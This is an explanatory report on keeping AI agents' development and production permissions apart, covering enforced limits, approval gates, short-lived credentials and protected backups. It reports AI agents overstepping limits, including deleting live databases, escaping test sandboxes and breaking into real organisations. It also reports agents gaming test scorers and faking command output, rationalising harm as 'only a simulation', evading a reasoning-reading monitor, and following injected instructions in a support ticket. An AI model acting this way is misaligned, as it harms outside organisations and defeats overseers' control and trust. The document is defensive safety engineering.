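| **Main cost** | Almost none | Computing time and some wrong refusals | Set-up work and lost usefulness |

The two percentages can't be compared, since one is a share of tasks and the other a share of dangerous actions. Multiplying them suggests that an instruction and a checking model together would let through about 2% of tempting tasks if they failed independently, but they don't seem to, because an ambiguous request can mislead both.

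Enforced limits fail in a different way, by leaving gaps. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching its environment for other credentials, much as the PocketOS agent did. Limiting one credential does little if the agent can find a stronger one, so an engineer has to test every route to the protected system.

Instructions are therefore good for shaping everyday behaviour, where an occasional overstep does little harm and someone can correct it. A model that checks the agent's actions can catch most of the remaining oversteps, and suits actions where the harm from a missed one is tolerable. If a single failure would be unacceptable, such as the loss of a live database and its backups, only an enforced limit is adequate, because it does not depend on a model's judgement.

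## Why forbid in production an action that was allowed in testing?

Suppose an agent has deleted and rebuilt test databases for a month without a mistake. That record gives no information about how much damage a mistake would do in production, and less than it seems to about how often one would happen. Both are reasons to withhold the permission on the live database, even though the model and the command are the same and an enforced limit has drawbacks.

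### The same command on live data

Programmers routinely delete tables in development to check that their software can rebuild them, and an agent that couldn't do this would be little help. If the agent deletes the wrong table, someone reruns a script to rebuild it. The command that erased Lemkin's records is ordinary in this kind of work.

Suppose an agent picks the wrong table once in every 2,000 deletions, and each deletion saves $5 of a programmer's time. In development, a mistake costs $30 to fix, which averages 1.5 cents per deletion, so the permission is worth granting. In production, a mistake might cost $200,000 in lost orders, refunds and overtime, which averages $100 per deletion. At the same error rate, the permission therefore loses about $95 per deletion in production. To break even, the agent would have to make no more than one mistake in 40,000 deletions. A company that could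 not survive a single $200,000 loss should refuse the permission even if the agent were that reliable.

Actions in production also affect other people. An email that goes to the programmer's own address in testing goes to a customer in production. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Its task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Browsing agents routinely submit forms, and submitting this one on a mock webpage would have affected nobody. The Philadelphia police pointed out that these cases involve real victims and grieving families.

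### Conditions missing from the test

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described a failure of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. For weeks she had used it on a small test inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval, and it did. When she gave it the same instruction for her real inbox, it began deleting messages without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

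Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary dropped her instruction to wait. This is her own diagnosis, but it fits what researchers have found about compaction. If she is right, a longer trial with the test inbox would not have revealed the problem, because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

Professional testers also fail to test some conditions. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had not learned from its pre-release checks that its models might behave this badly. It had never run a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and was impossible to solve within the permitted area. The runs that went wrong had also lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic is now adding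 tests with thousands of steps, tasks that are impossible as specified, and settings with several agents.

All of those conditions are common in production. Jobs run for a long time, customers ask for things that nobody can deliver, and one agent's work conflicts with another's. Engineers can reproduce in a test only the production conditions they have thought of. According to Anthropic, building tests that are representative of live behaviour is an open research problem.

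### Models that believe they are in a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this as one reason auditing may become harder as models improve. But in Anthropic's own results, models acted harmfully when they thought the setting was fake.

The company simulated the incidents in a capture-the-flag exercise, where the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data that it could reach only by going outside its permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 usually treated the whole environment as simulated, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the infrastructure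 was real and decided that those it dealt with were bots or actors.

The models were right, since the setting was a simulation. This doesn't show that they would recognize real consequences in production and behave better there, because in the incidents themselves, two of the models decided that the real internet was a simulation. One of them, Mythos 5, had noted early on that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then rejected that possibility, partly because the computers it could see showed the year as 2026.

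The belief may also have been an excuse. Researchers at Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify continuing.

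Such reasoning can also mislead a second model. One of the company's monitors, which reads an agent's reasoning along with its actions, would have flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

The habit may come partly from training, much of which takes place on mock websites and applications. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the setting was simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it was in "a sandbox anyway". Nobody lost any money, but an agent that excuses such actions in a sandbox may also take them in production if it mistakes production for a test.

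This evidence comes from one company's models, and Mythos 5 was unusually bad among them. The percentages are also probably too high, because the software running the simulation tried to provoke misbehaviour. An organisation still has reason to doubt that an agent will behave in production as it did in a test, whether it behaved well or badly in the test.

### Rare faults and large numbers

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 actions has a 95% chance of not appearing in a test of 500 actions. If the company then deploys the agent and it takes 20,000 actions a day, the fault will occur about twice a day, even though the agent is no worse than it was in the test. A few hundred clean trials are clearly too few to justify confidence that the agent has no fault this rare.

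Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how easily such faults stay hidden. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six, or one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Even the larger search missed an incident from January, which was found in August in a set of transcripts that the search had skipped.

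The figure of one in 23,500 does not measure how often agents fail in live use, because the models were following instructions to attack a target and the harm also depended on an internet connection that should not have existed. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise, and all four attacked the same company.

The calculation of two faults a day assumes that faults occur independently, but they can cluster because copies of an agent usually share a model and instructions. A condition that causes a fault in one copy can cause it in all of them. An average of two faults a day might therefore mean several weeks with few or no faults followed by a day with fifty, and a company that had planned for two a day would be unprepared.

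### Tests that harmed outsiders

Actions in a test environment can have real consequences, as several incidents in 2026 showed. This weakens the case for giving agents looser permissions in testing than in production.

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes meant to be sealed. Agents got out and reached the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research then examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their recorded reasoning shows that they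 did so most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into giving them a better score.

The agents also interfered with the evidence by faking command output in more than 96 transcripts. The cases the investigators saw were easy to notice, and the agents seem to have been trying out the method. Still, a test that gives agents enough freedom to alter its records is less useful as well as less safe.

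The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. Its terms excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's planned fixes. Greenblatt says OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the six harmful runs. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It got into a database and accessed several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed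 it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation and stopped after identifying its target as real. By the time Anthropic published its report, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and that the models' conduct was also at fault.

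Wide permissions can be safe in a properly sealed test, but testers sometimes open the internet connection on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did so when it tested Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The Institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

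Less dramatic work also caused problems. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a paid account, and got around limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, and judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

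*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), the suspension will last until the company is confident that it can control its agents. This is a sacrifice for a company that sells agents for searching the web and operating computers.

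### Wide permissions need a sealed environment

The agents in the security tests had more freedom than the same models have in production. Anthropic runs such tests without the safeguards it puts on released models, because it wants to measure what the model itself can do. It later found that those safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents. Developers run these tests before release, so they were giving models the most freedom when they understood them least, and relying on the isolation of the test environment to prevent harm.

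Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests and built software that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to leave a test, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now run them without internet access by default and check the isolation before every evaluation. They must also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a task can't be completed.

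Anthropic also now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no access but does, it can treat anything it reaches as part of the simulation. The first wording still applies if the isolation fails, although it is only an instruction.

Moving an agent from testing to production can mean adding some permissions as well as removing others. An agent in development can safely delete every table in a disposable database, but the same agent in production should not be able to delete every table in the live one. The production agent may, however, need to email customers and charge their cards, which an agent in development has no reason to do. A test agent can have more freedom inside its environment if it is less able to affect anything outside it.

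Most companies don't ask their agents to hack anything, and Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use. But it also simulated ordinary software and data engineering tasks that an agent could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The trend is encouraging for companies that use the newest models, but an ordinary development environment is usually far less isolated than a security test. It often has internet access, and it may contain a stray credential for production, as PocketOS's did.

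### Does a restricted test measure the wrong system?

A strong objection to using different permissions in testing and production is that the company then deploys a different system from the one it tested. An agent may complete every task in a test where it can read any file and restart any service. In production it has neither permission, so it meets refusals for the first time, and nobody knows how it will react.

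Models react differently to being blocked. Anthropic replayed parts of its incidents with the checking model from Claude Code's auto mode switched on. When the checker blocked Opus 4.7, the agent generally gave up its attack on the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. These were small experiments, but they suggest that an agent's response to a refusal needs its own test, which a company can't run if it grants every permission during testing.

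Restricting the test more than production can hide how the agent would behave once deployed. If the test database rejects every deletion, engineers can't find out whether the agent would have deleted the right records. Cutting off internet access has the same drawback for an agent whose job is to search the internet. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of live access against its risks.

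The objection is right about what such tests can measure. It supports a test in which the agent meets the same permissions and refusals as it will in production, while its actions affect only copies. It doesn't justify letting the test touch real systems. It also doesn't justify giving the live agent every permission it had in the test, because even a perfectly realistic test doesn't reduce the harm a mistake would do.

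### Production permissions on simulated systems

This is the usual answer. For the shop's customer-service agent, the engineers run the test with the same model, instructions, tools and approval gates that the agent will have in production. Its test credential permits the same operations but works only on the copy. The tools connect to a database of invented customers, a payment service that records charges without making them, and a mail server that stores messages without sending them.

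If the agent requests a change that its live credential would not allow, the test copy of the database rejects it, as the real one would. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the engineers see the error in the log and no money moves. They can then reset everything and run the same case a thousand times, or change one detail and see whether the agent still behaves correctly.

In testing, an agent's tools don't even need working systems behind them. In some experiments, Anthropic had another language model write the result of every tool call. This let Anthropic study a model it had deliberately trained in flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, that model attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models Anthropic tested did so. Anthropic could not have justified running the same comparison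 against real systems.

This kind of test shows how the agent behaves when all of its limits work. To learn what it would do if one failed, the engineers need to remove that limit in a separate test, for example by giving the agent a credential that permits deletion. That test requires stronger isolation, since the agent has a permission its owners would not trust it with in production.

Both tests depend on how closely the copy matches production. Yue's test inbox let her check the same instruction on messages that didn't matter, but it was too small for the result to carry over to her real inbox. A useful copy needs a realistic volume of data, jobs of realistic length, and some of the broken records and slow services that the agent will encounter in production. Building one can be a substantial project.

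A poor copy also brings back the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. Anthropic notes that its simulations included messages supposedly from people, and that a model might notice another language model had written them. If a model behaves recklessly because it has correctly recognized a simulation, engineers learn little about how it would treat real customers. More convincing messages help, but nobody can build a full copy of the web, so simulated browsing will leave out many of the pages and people that a live agent would encounter.

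## How are development and production permissions kept apart?

Testing on copies is safe only if nothing in the test environment gives the agent a way into the live systems. Engineers keep the two apart with separate databases and cloud accounts, separate network routes, a distinct identity for each agent, and credentials that expire when a task ends. Each measure prevents only some failures, and a forgotten access token can let an agent bypass most of them.

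### Rules that predate agents

Current standards keep the separation rules that organisations first wrote for human programmers. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), reproduced on the reference site myctrl.tools, is a catalogue of safeguards from NIST, the US standards institute. Under *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments*, an organisation analyses each change in a separate environment before making it in the operational one. The two may share hardware if software keeps them apart, but testing must not affect operations, and live information must not enter the test environment by accident. *CM-5(5) Privilege Limitation For Production And Operation* restricts who can change live systems and requires regular reviews of those privileges. One reason it gives is that developers sometimes don't know which business activities depend on a system. An agent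 that has seen only the files for its task is at least as likely not to know.

The 2022 edition of the international security standard ISO 27001 has one sentence on the subject, listed in Cloudaware's *8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments*: the environments "shall be separated and secured". The standard's companion guidance is more flexible. According to ISMS.online, a company that sells compliance software, it lets organisations deliberately blur the distinction between environments, for example by having staff test a product through actual use.

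The EU's rules for algorithmic trading are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to run certain tests of their trading algorithms in an environment separate from production and used specifically for testing and development. A firm may rent this environment from a vendor but remains fully responsible for the testing. The regulation defines production broadly, to include market data, dependent databases, risk controls and the systems that process completed trades. This definition suits agents too, because an agent can do damage through a connected database as easily as through the main application.

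### Separate databases, accounts and networks

A separate development database with its own password would have saved Lemkin's records. This separation doesn't protect the live database if somebody gives the agent its address and password, as the developer did in July 2026.

Replit's *Development and production databases* describes one way to separate development from production. The app's code always reads its database address from `DATABASE_URL`, which holds the development address in the agent's sessions and the production address in the published app, so nobody has to edit the code when it goes live. A user can bypass this separation by storing the address of another database, perhaps one at a different hosting company. The code may then use that database, which Replit's restrictions don't cover, in both environments.

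A cloud account holds databases, servers, stored files, backups and the settings that determine who can do what. If development and production share an account, an administrator's credential for that account gives access to both. If they have separate accounts, a development credential gives no access to production unless someone has linked the two, for example through a deployment service with rights in both.

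Network rules work even when the agent has a valid password. The live database can refuse every connection from the development network, so a production password left in a development file won't work from there. Engineers can also restrict outgoing traffic, and OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to let an agent's environment contact only approved addresses. Rules based on addresses can't block harmful requests to an address the agent needs without blocking the legitimate ones too. For example, a hosting company's management service may use the same address for staging and production, in which case a production token would work from the development network.

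### An identity for each agent

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend giving every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. Under this guidance, the organisation keeps a register of these identities and keys and refuses any agent or key that isn't on it. Agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

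Suppose instead that the shop's coding agent uses an engineer's login. It can do everything the engineer can do, including work on production unrelated to its task, and its actions appear in the logs as the engineer's. If the agent has its own identity, the shop can give it fewer permissions and shut it off without locking the engineer out.

Giving an agent its own identity doesn't limit what it can do. An agent with an administrator's role can still delete everything, although the log will record which agent did it. Microsoft's security guidance from July 2026 describes how an agent can end up with too much access. A team gives it a broad read-only role because that is quick to set up. Later they want the agent to fix the problems it finds, so they add more write access than the job needs and never revisit the decision. Microsoft recommends keeping the identity stable and making the extra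 privileges temporary.

### Credentials for one task

A temporary privilege is usually a short-lived credential tied to one task. The agent normally has no write access, and an issuing service creates the credential only when a task requires a change. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

Expiry limits the danger of forgotten tokens, since a token left in an old file becomes harmless once it expires, while a permanent one keeps all its permissions. But expiry does little to prevent misuse while the token is valid. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a ten-minute token would leave time for more than sixty such deletions in a row. Tokens therefore need narrow permissions as well as short lifetimes.

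It is hard to make an agent's credentials narrow enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares the main types. The common kind of delegated token can specify that an agent may send email, but not to whom, about what or for which task. A second type works only for a sender that also holds a particular cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it, but it doesn't prove that the agent is acting for an authorised purpose. A third type, called workload identity, proves which program is running but not on whose behalf. The paper recommends combining all three and adding a record of the task and of everyone who passed the authority along.

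*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege is more practical for agents than it was for people. Companies gave employees permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. However capable an agent is, it can't misuse a credential it never receives. This is true of the withheld credential, but the argument assumes that the software interprets the task correctly and that the agent can't find an equivalent credential elsewhere. Vague requests already mislead the models that check agents' actions, and they could mislead this software too.

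### One database change, from draft to live

Suppose the shop asks its coding agent to make a phone number required for every order. The agent's credential covers only the development database. The agent writes a migration that adds a required phone-number field to the orders table, then runs it there. The migration succeeds because the agent has just rebuilt this database and the orders table is empty.

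The agent submits the migration as a proposed change but cannot accept it. A separate program then tries the migration on a fresh copy of the production database, which holds 40,000 old orders. The migration fails because it adds a required field for which none of those orders has a value. The agent revises the migration so that the field can be blank for old orders, and the second attempt succeeds. Replit's publishing process has a similar step. It flags changes that could remove data and lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of production before approving them.

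A reviewer at the shop reads the migration and the test result, and approves that exact version. Jarmak stresses that a test result is valid only for the version tested. The shop can enforce this by storing a digital fingerprint of the approved file and refusing to run any file that doesn't match. If the agent changes the file after approval, even to improve it, the new version goes back to the reviewer.

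A deployment program, not the agent, applies the migration, using a credential the agent can't access. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a design in which agents hold no standing write credentials. Instead, a broker issues a credential for a single transaction and ties it to a cryptographically signed description of the approved action, so the credential can't be used for anything else.

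Database permissions alone may be too coarse for this. In PostgreSQL, which Replit and Supabase both use, adding a column requires the rights of the table's owner, who can also delete the table, and no setting allows one and forbids the other. The protection has to come from the deployment program, which runs the approved file and accepts no other commands. Jarmak similarly suggests that any platform with coarse permissions have a service in front of it that accepts only specific kinds of request.

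Finally, the program checks the live database to confirm that the new field exists. This matters most if the program crashes halfway, because a change can take effect before the program records the result. Running the migration again without checking could fail or, with other kinds of change, apply the change twice.

*ESAA* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes two trials of a strict version of this arrangement, in which agents could not write files themselves. They submitted structured proposals, which ordinary software validated and applied. One project had nine tasks and the other had fifty, of which the agents had finished 31 when the paper was written. The overhead was small, at an estimated 200 to 500 tokens (units of text) per model call and less than a second per recorded event. The validating software never rejected anything in either project, so the trials show that agents can work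 under such a restriction but not how well it would catch a harmful proposal.

The shop's arrangement still depends on the reviewer noticing a harmful migration. Many deployment programs also run scripts stored in the same project as the code. If the agent can edit those scripts, it can add a command that the deployment program will run with the production credential. The reviewer therefore has to check changes to the scripts as carefully as the migration, before anything runs them.

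### What an agent can effectively do

An agent's effective permissions are everything it can do with any credential, account or service it can reach, regardless of its assigned role. To find them, an engineer lists what the agent can reach, adds what each item gives access to, and repeats this until there is nothing new to add.

The shop's agent may have a role that only lets it read orders, while its working folder contains a deployment token that can read the company's store of secrets. That store holds the database administrator's password, so the agent can delete the database in three steps, even though its role doesn't let it delete an order. Jarmak's list of things to trace includes file permissions, network routes and any service that will act for the agent. The list should also include the ability to edit an access policy, since an agent that can change the policy can give itself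 whatever the policy controls.

Stray credentials are the simplest way for the separation between development and production to fail. OpenAI warns that code an agent writes can use any file, credential or network connection in its environment. Storing a credential securely doesn't help if software then copies it into that environment. OpenAI recommends a credential broker outside the environment. The agent sends a request without the credential, and the broker adds it if the destination is approved. This keeps the agent from copying the credential, but the agent can still send a harmful request through the broker if the credential's permissions are too broad.

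Agents can also move credentials. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster inside the company. An inventory made before that job would have listed the token as being on one engineer's machine. In another case from the log, an agent tried to run migrations on a production database.

A service account is a login for software rather than a person. If five agents share one, it needs every permission that any of them needs, so each agent gets the permissions of all five. Microsoft says that shared secrets also destroy accountability and make revocation slow and incomplete. If a company suspects one agent, it must either leave the shared credential active or cut off the other four agents too.

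Permissions that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read a shop's customer files and email suppliers can send the customer list to a supplier, which an agent with only one of those permissions can't do. Microsoft therefore advises companies to analyse an agent's combined permissions as well as each role.

An agent can also gain access through other agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a fictional procurement agent with broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that acts for someone who lacks them. The shop would have the same problem if a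 deployment agent accepted requests from its development agent without checking who sent them.

When an agent starts a sub-agent, *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends giving the sub-agent only the tools and data its task requires, instead of everything the parent agent has. Fixed roles alone can't ensure this, because the parent may invent the subtask while it works. Separate software has to check each permission request against the task, and the parent should not approve the request. ASD's ACSC and its partners also want every grant to have an expiry time and a record of who passed it to whom.

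### Backups beyond the agent's reach

Backups need a stricter boundary than other systems because they must survive when everything else fails. Jarmak's rule is that no credential available to an agent should let it delete, rewrite or replace recovery material, or shorten how long the company keeps it.

People easily overlook the retention period. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days and an agent changes the setting to one day, the storage system will delete 29 days of backups even though the agent never issued a delete command. It's also easy to miss a credential that can't touch backups directly but can take on the role of backup administrator.

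Jarmak would put control of backups in a separate administrative domain that an agent cannot gain access to even by requesting extra privileges. If an agent needs to know when the last backup finished or whether a trial restoration worked, it can check a read-only monitoring page.

Even a protected backup lacks anything written after it was made, and it may contain damage that nobody noticed in time. If an agent has been corrupting addresses for six weeks and the shop keeps backups for 30 days, every surviving backup includes corrupted addresses.

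Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence for this approach to containment is thin. It consists of two practitioners' accounts, one of a database lost together with its backups and one of a year of agent deployments inside a company. No controlled study compares organisations that separate permissions this way with those that don't. The case for protected backups doesn't depend much on such a study, because a credential that the backup system rejects can't delete the backups. It is much less certain how often this protection will be needed.

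### Testing the boundary both ways

A diagram of permissions may be out of date or wrong, so engineers have to try the boundary. Jarmak sets out three checks, and the configuration passes only if all of them succeed:

| Credential | Attempted action | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's ordinary one | A forbidden change | The protected system refuses it |
| The temporary one for the task | The approved change | It works |
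| The temporary one for the task | Similar destructive actions | The protected system refuses them |

Testing only the approved action doesn't show engineers what else the credential permits. But if they test only the forbidden actions, they may approve a system that blocks everything, including the repair it was supposed to allow. They might discover this during an outage, when somebody under pressure is likely to issue an administrator's credential instead.

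A refused command is evidence of a permission limit only if the permissions caused the refusal. The agent may decline to delete a table that its credential would let it delete, so the engineers need to send the command directly, using that credential. They also need to rule out errors caused by a mistyped address. In one of Jarmak's own test systems, the operating system refused the agent's attempts to write to the protected files because they belonged to a different user of the computer.

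Testing a forbidden deletion on live data is risky because the data could be lost if the deletion isn't blocked. The shop could instead create a worthless table in the production database and run the command on that. The result applies to the real tables only if they have the same permissions, which the engineers have to check separately.

A passed check applies only to the configuration tested that day. Jarmak advises repeating the checks after any change to a role, a permission, a tool or a route by which one service acts for another. Hosting companies also change what their tokens allow, so regular tests are sensible even when the shop has changed nothing.

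### What agent platforms do by default

Many customers never change the settings they start with, so defaults determine much of the separation in practice. They vary widely.

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, can add changes only to a single branch, a separate line of work, and can't approve them or merge them into the main version. The person who gave it the task can't approve them either, so nobody can use the agent to get around a rule that a second person must review the code. Automated workflows, which might run the agent's code with their own credentials, don't run until a person with write access starts them.

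OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a different method for Codex cloud, the hosted version of its coding agent. A setup phase can use the network and the customer's stored secrets. The software then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline.

Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, the checking model trusts only the current folder and the servers already linked to the project. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a commentator's summary, lists production deployments, migrations and granting permissions among the actions that auto mode blocks by default. Auto mode also suspends any broad permission the user granted earlier, such as one to run every command.

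Supabase, a database host, provides a connector that lets other companies' agents work on its customers' databases. Supabase tells customers never to connect it to production data, because it is designed only for development and testing. But by default, agents can use the connector to run any database command and apply migrations. Customers must turn on read-only mode and limit the connector to a single project themselves.

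| Product | Default | What the default leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Agent can change only the development database | Connections to outside databases that the user adds |
| Copilot cloud agent | One branch, no merging, and a firewall on internet access | Owners can let workflows run without approval |
| Codex cloud | No stored secrets and no internet while the agent works | Owners can turn on internet access |
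| Claude Code auto mode | A model blocks production changes | The model can misjudge an action |
| Supabase connector | Agent can change data in any of the user's projects | Most of the separation, until the customer configures it |

Defaults are strictest in products where the agent works inside the vendor's own environment, because the vendor controls the credentials and the network. A connector has to work with whatever the customer already has, and its maker can't tell whether a project is a test or a live business. That explains the permissive settings, though Supabase could still have made read-only mode the default.

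An agent with read-only access can still leak confidential data. Supabase gives the example of a customer who files a support ticket containing hidden instructions to copy a confidential table into the reply. A developer asks an agent to read the ticket, and the agent follows the instructions. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, the company calls this kind of attack its main concern even in read-only mode, and says that no customer has reported a leak through the connector. Separate databases help because an agent that can reach only invented customer records can't leak real ones.

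### What separation costs

Keeping development separate from production can add little direct expense. Replit includes the development database free and charges for computing time and storage in production. But a large company that wants a full-size copy of its systems may pay nearly as much for the copy as for the original.

Keeping the copy accurate is harder. Replit's publishing tool carries over changes to tables and columns, but not database functions, automatic triggers or access permissions. A feature that relies on a trigger can therefore work in development and fail when it goes live. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a thread on Replit's user forum, an experienced user complained that "a huge chunk" of the process for changing a database's structure was missing. This is one person's opinion, but people who find the official route too awkward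 have a reason to give the agent production access instead.

Testing on a copy of the live data exposes faults like the one in the shop's migration, but it also puts customers' details in an environment with looser access. Supabase suggests disguising the data. This works if the disguise keeps the features that break software, such as blank fields and badly formatted addresses, and removes everything that identifies a customer, but those aims can conflict.

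Repairs also take longer when the agent can't make them. Suppose an outage costs the shop $500 a minute. The agent finds the cause in two minutes, then waits 20 minutes for an engineer to approve a fix. That wait costs $10,000, or $20,000 a year if there are two such outages. Requiring approval is worth that cost if it prevents a $200,000 accident at least once every ten years. A business with frequent outages and excellent backups might reasonably let the agent make repairs without approval.

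The shop can shorten the wait without giving the agent general write access. In Jarmak's example, an agent investigating a failed release can read the logs, settings and running version at any time, so the diagnosis isn't delayed. It then requests one specific repair, such as returning one service to its previous version, and receives a credential that covers only that repair. Broad read access matters because the company with a year of agent deployments found that agents with too narrow a view made decisions from incomplete information. If an engineer has to approve every small command, the requests start to look alike and the engineer may approve them by reflex. Jarmak proposes approving a whole plan for one service at once, while keeping deletions and permission changes as separate decisions.

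Prepared repairs won't cover every emergency, so many companies keep a powerful credential for engineers to use in a crisis. Companies have to store it where no agent can read it, because any agent that can read it effectively has its permissions.

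## Which actions may an agent take without human approval?

Separate credentials determine what an agent can do, but an organisation must also decide which of those actions may take effect before anyone reviews them. Companies that publish their rules generally let an agent act alone when a mistake would be minor and easy to undo. They require a person's approval for more serious actions or leave them to people. Approval protects less than it seems to, because people who face a long series of prompts approve almost all of them.

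### How organisations sort actions

The usual starting point is how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the shop's customer-service agent sends one refund in 100 to the wrong customer, and a manager's review takes two minutes and costs $1.30. On $20 refunds, errors cost an average of 20 cents per refund, so review would lose money even if the manager caught every error. On $2,000 refunds, the average is $20, and review saves money if the manager catches at least about one error in 15.

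Whether an action can be reversed also matters, and that depends on who else it has affected. The shop can correct a wrong stock figure in its own database, but if the agent has used that figure to order 500 lamps, the shop may owe a supplier money. IMDA warns that an action becomes harder to reverse once it creates obligations such as a contract or a sale. It lists permanent deletions, messages and payments as irreversible actions for which organisations can require approval. Requiring approval for every message would make a customer-service agent almost useless, so the shop also has to weigh severity. It might let the agent answer questions about delivery times but require a manager to approve any message that promises money.

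Some triggers for human approval depend on the circumstances rather than the type of action. IMDA suggests asking for approval when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, or when a purchase exceeds a limit the user has set.

An organisation also has to consider whether a person could realistically review the action. An engineer can check a one-line change to a setting, but nobody can usefully approve 40,000 price updates every night. IMDA points out that people who rely on an agent to write code may lack the expertise to judge it. If an action can't be properly reviewed but is harmless, the organisation can automate it and inspect a sample afterwards. If it is dangerous, a nominal approver adds little protection, and the organisation should limit the action in some other way or withhold the permission.

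### Dayos's IT help desk

IMDA's framework includes a worked example from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work. Dayos replaced its own help-desk system with an agent that reads each request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before starting, the company scored every type of ticket on the severity of an error, the reversibility of the action and the feasibility of human review. The scores produced three groups:

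| Share of tickets | Examples | Dayos's assessment | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Low severity, fully reversible | Propose a solution and carry it out once the employee who asked confirms it |
| **30%** | Failed connections between systems, changes to the categories in the company's accounts | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Diagnose the problem and write up a fix, which an engineer must approve |
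| **10%** | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | High severity, hard to reverse | Nothing |

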